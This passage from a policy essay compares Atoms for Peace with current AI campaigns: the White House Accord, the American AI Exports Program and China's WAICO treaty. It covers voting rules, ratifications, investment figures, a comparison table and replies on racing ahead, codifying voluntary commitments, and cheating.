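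WAICO's powers are also uncertain. It has a Secretariat and a Council, where all the members make decisions. Two thirds of the members must be present, and if they can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 of them could carry a decision. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually issue binding principles without a new treaty. It may also take money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims.

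The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. The IAEA's Statute needed eighteen, including at least three from a list of five leading nuclear countries. Magliveras worries that if only three states joined at first, two could hold a meeting and one could pass a decision if the other abstained. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislators ratified the treaty on 6 November. The Foreign Ministry claimed that being the first country to ratify showed China's sincerity and commitment, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

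Russia's government followed later that month and told its Foreign Ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian decree and the treaty taking effect, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two.

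### What the governments and companies are building

The warhead count gave historians one number to set beside Eisenhower's promises. AI has no such number, so the figures below measure different things.

- In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That is an average of $125 billion a year, though it was an announcement and not money already spent.
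- In its budget request for 2026, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, such as drones that can operate with little human control.
- Xinhua says that China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, or about $175 billion.
- In May 2024 China set up the third of its state funds for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion.

The Pentagon's request is the closest of these to an arms budget, and it is much smaller than Stargate. That fits what we know about who builds AI in the United States, but it makes the second question harder. If the most dangerous systems come out of commercial data centres, as many people in the industry now fear, military budgets leave out most of the buildup. The Chinese figure of 1.2 trillion yuan measures the size of an industry and includes much harmless business. These numbers are a poor guide to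 who is ahead, but they matter here because none of the three campaigns limits any of them.

The table gives the answers to all six questions, with Atoms for Peace for comparison.

| Question | Atoms for Peace | White House Accord | AI Exports Program | China's plan and WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cost anything useful in the race? | Very little | Staff and auditors, no slowdown | Little, and sales bring in revenue | Cannot be told yet |
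| Is the buildup on the table? | No | No | No | No, civilian AI only |
| Who planned it, and for whom? | Eisenhower and his adviser on psychological warfare, for the public at home and abroad | White House and companies, for customers and the public; exact roles cannot be told yet | White House and Commerce Department, for foreign buyers | Chinese government, mainly for the Global South |
| Could recipients misuse what they get, and did checks come first? | Yes, and checks were uneven | It shares nothing; company controls are due by January 2027 | Yes; checks on chips are in force, but not on weights | Yes, with open models; no inspection |
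| Did the planners expect the rival to accept? | They planned for either answer | It makes no offer to a rival | No, it excludes China | Cannot be told yet |
| Is there a lasting body with powers? | IAEA, weak until the 1960s | No; whether a law follows cannot be told yet | No international body | A new body; its powers cannot be told yet |
| Figure for the buildup | 1,169 warheads in 1953, 18,638 in 1960 | Stargate, up to $500 billion over four years | Pentagon request of $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 | Core AI industries worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 |

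The two American campaigns share one buildup, so the figures in their columns are interchangeable.

### Washington's open promise to win

Much of what Washington does is poorly described as a "responsible-AI campaign". Eisenhower's publicists played down the American origin of the peaceful atom, whereas the exports programme has "American" in its name and requires a minimum share of the hardware to be American. The government describes its overall plan as a race it intends to win. According to ITHome, the *Wall Street Journal* has reported that the administration also plans a list of more than 25 "national champions", companies it would help to win foreign markets. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic may be among them, and all three signed the Accord.

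In 2026 Washington also put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos and Fable, and later lifted them. Withholding a dangerous model may be responsible, but it does not share the technology. GPPi treats the controls as a problem for European governments, so they evidently worried allies as well as rivals. GPPi expects any American administration to use access to advanced AI as "a carrot and stick" for as long as American companies keep their lead.

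This openness weakens the parallel with the 1950s. Foreign governments can't easily mistake a sales campaign for a peace offer, and a government that says it wants to win is not using generosity to hide its buildup. Only the fourth question, about what a buyer could do with the goods, still applies to the exports programme. The Accord is closer to the older kind of campaign because it asks the public to trust that someone is taking care. China's campaign is also closer to that kind, because officials talk about sharing AI's benefits with everyone while the treaty leaves out military work.

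### What supporters can say in reply

Supporters of the Accord can point out that voluntary steps often become law. The signatories write that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Arnold & Porter add that such commitments can also gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that never signed. A court or regulator could then hold a careless developer to the Accord's standard without a new act of Congress.

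The nuclear record partly supports them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned voluntary inspection into a duty for most of the world, but only once Washington and Moscow both wanted it, and the duty fell mainly on the countries without bombs. If the Accord follows that pattern, the law may end up strict for newcomers and loose for the six companies that wrote the first draft. The companies could also use the Accord to argue that a law is unnecessary. It will be easier to judge which way things are going after the January deadline.

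A second reply is that a country may have to win the race before anyone can limit it. On this view, a leader that slows down hands the lead to a rival that may not care about limits. The National Security Council reasoned similarly in 1953. A supporter can add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came a year after the American arsenal reached its peak. But the IAEA's historian David Fischer attributed Moscow's change of mind about inspection mainly to West Germany, and the largest American cuts came only with the Soviet collapse. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s, yet it kept building more.

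The argument for winning first may be stronger for AI than it was for bombs. If very capable AI helps its owner build better AI, the first country to get there might keep its lead, whereas a country with a few hundred bombs could deter one with thousands. But a rival who believes this has strong reason to hurry and to distrust any limits the winner later proposes. Supporters of winning first also need to say how large a lead would be enough. Without a figure or a test, they can use the argument to justify the buildup indefinitely, as nearly happened in the 1950s.

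The third reply is that a rival may cheat, which is a serious objection to any limit that outsiders can't check. Iraq hid a weapons programme while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the November chip rules exist largely because American officials expect Chinese companies to get computing power through third countries. A limit on training runs would need a way to see who is running what, and the methods for that are still only proposals. China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI in late September 2026, which might be a place to work on these methods.

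But the fear of cheating applies to only some of the steps a government could take. A government can hire auditors who are free to publish what they find, or check a buyer before delivery, without giving an advantage to a rival that breaks its word. Even when limiting the buildup itself, it can start with a small step. The United States and the Soviet Union cut production of bomb material in 1964 with no inspectors on either side, though President Johnson could take that risk because the United States already had plenty.
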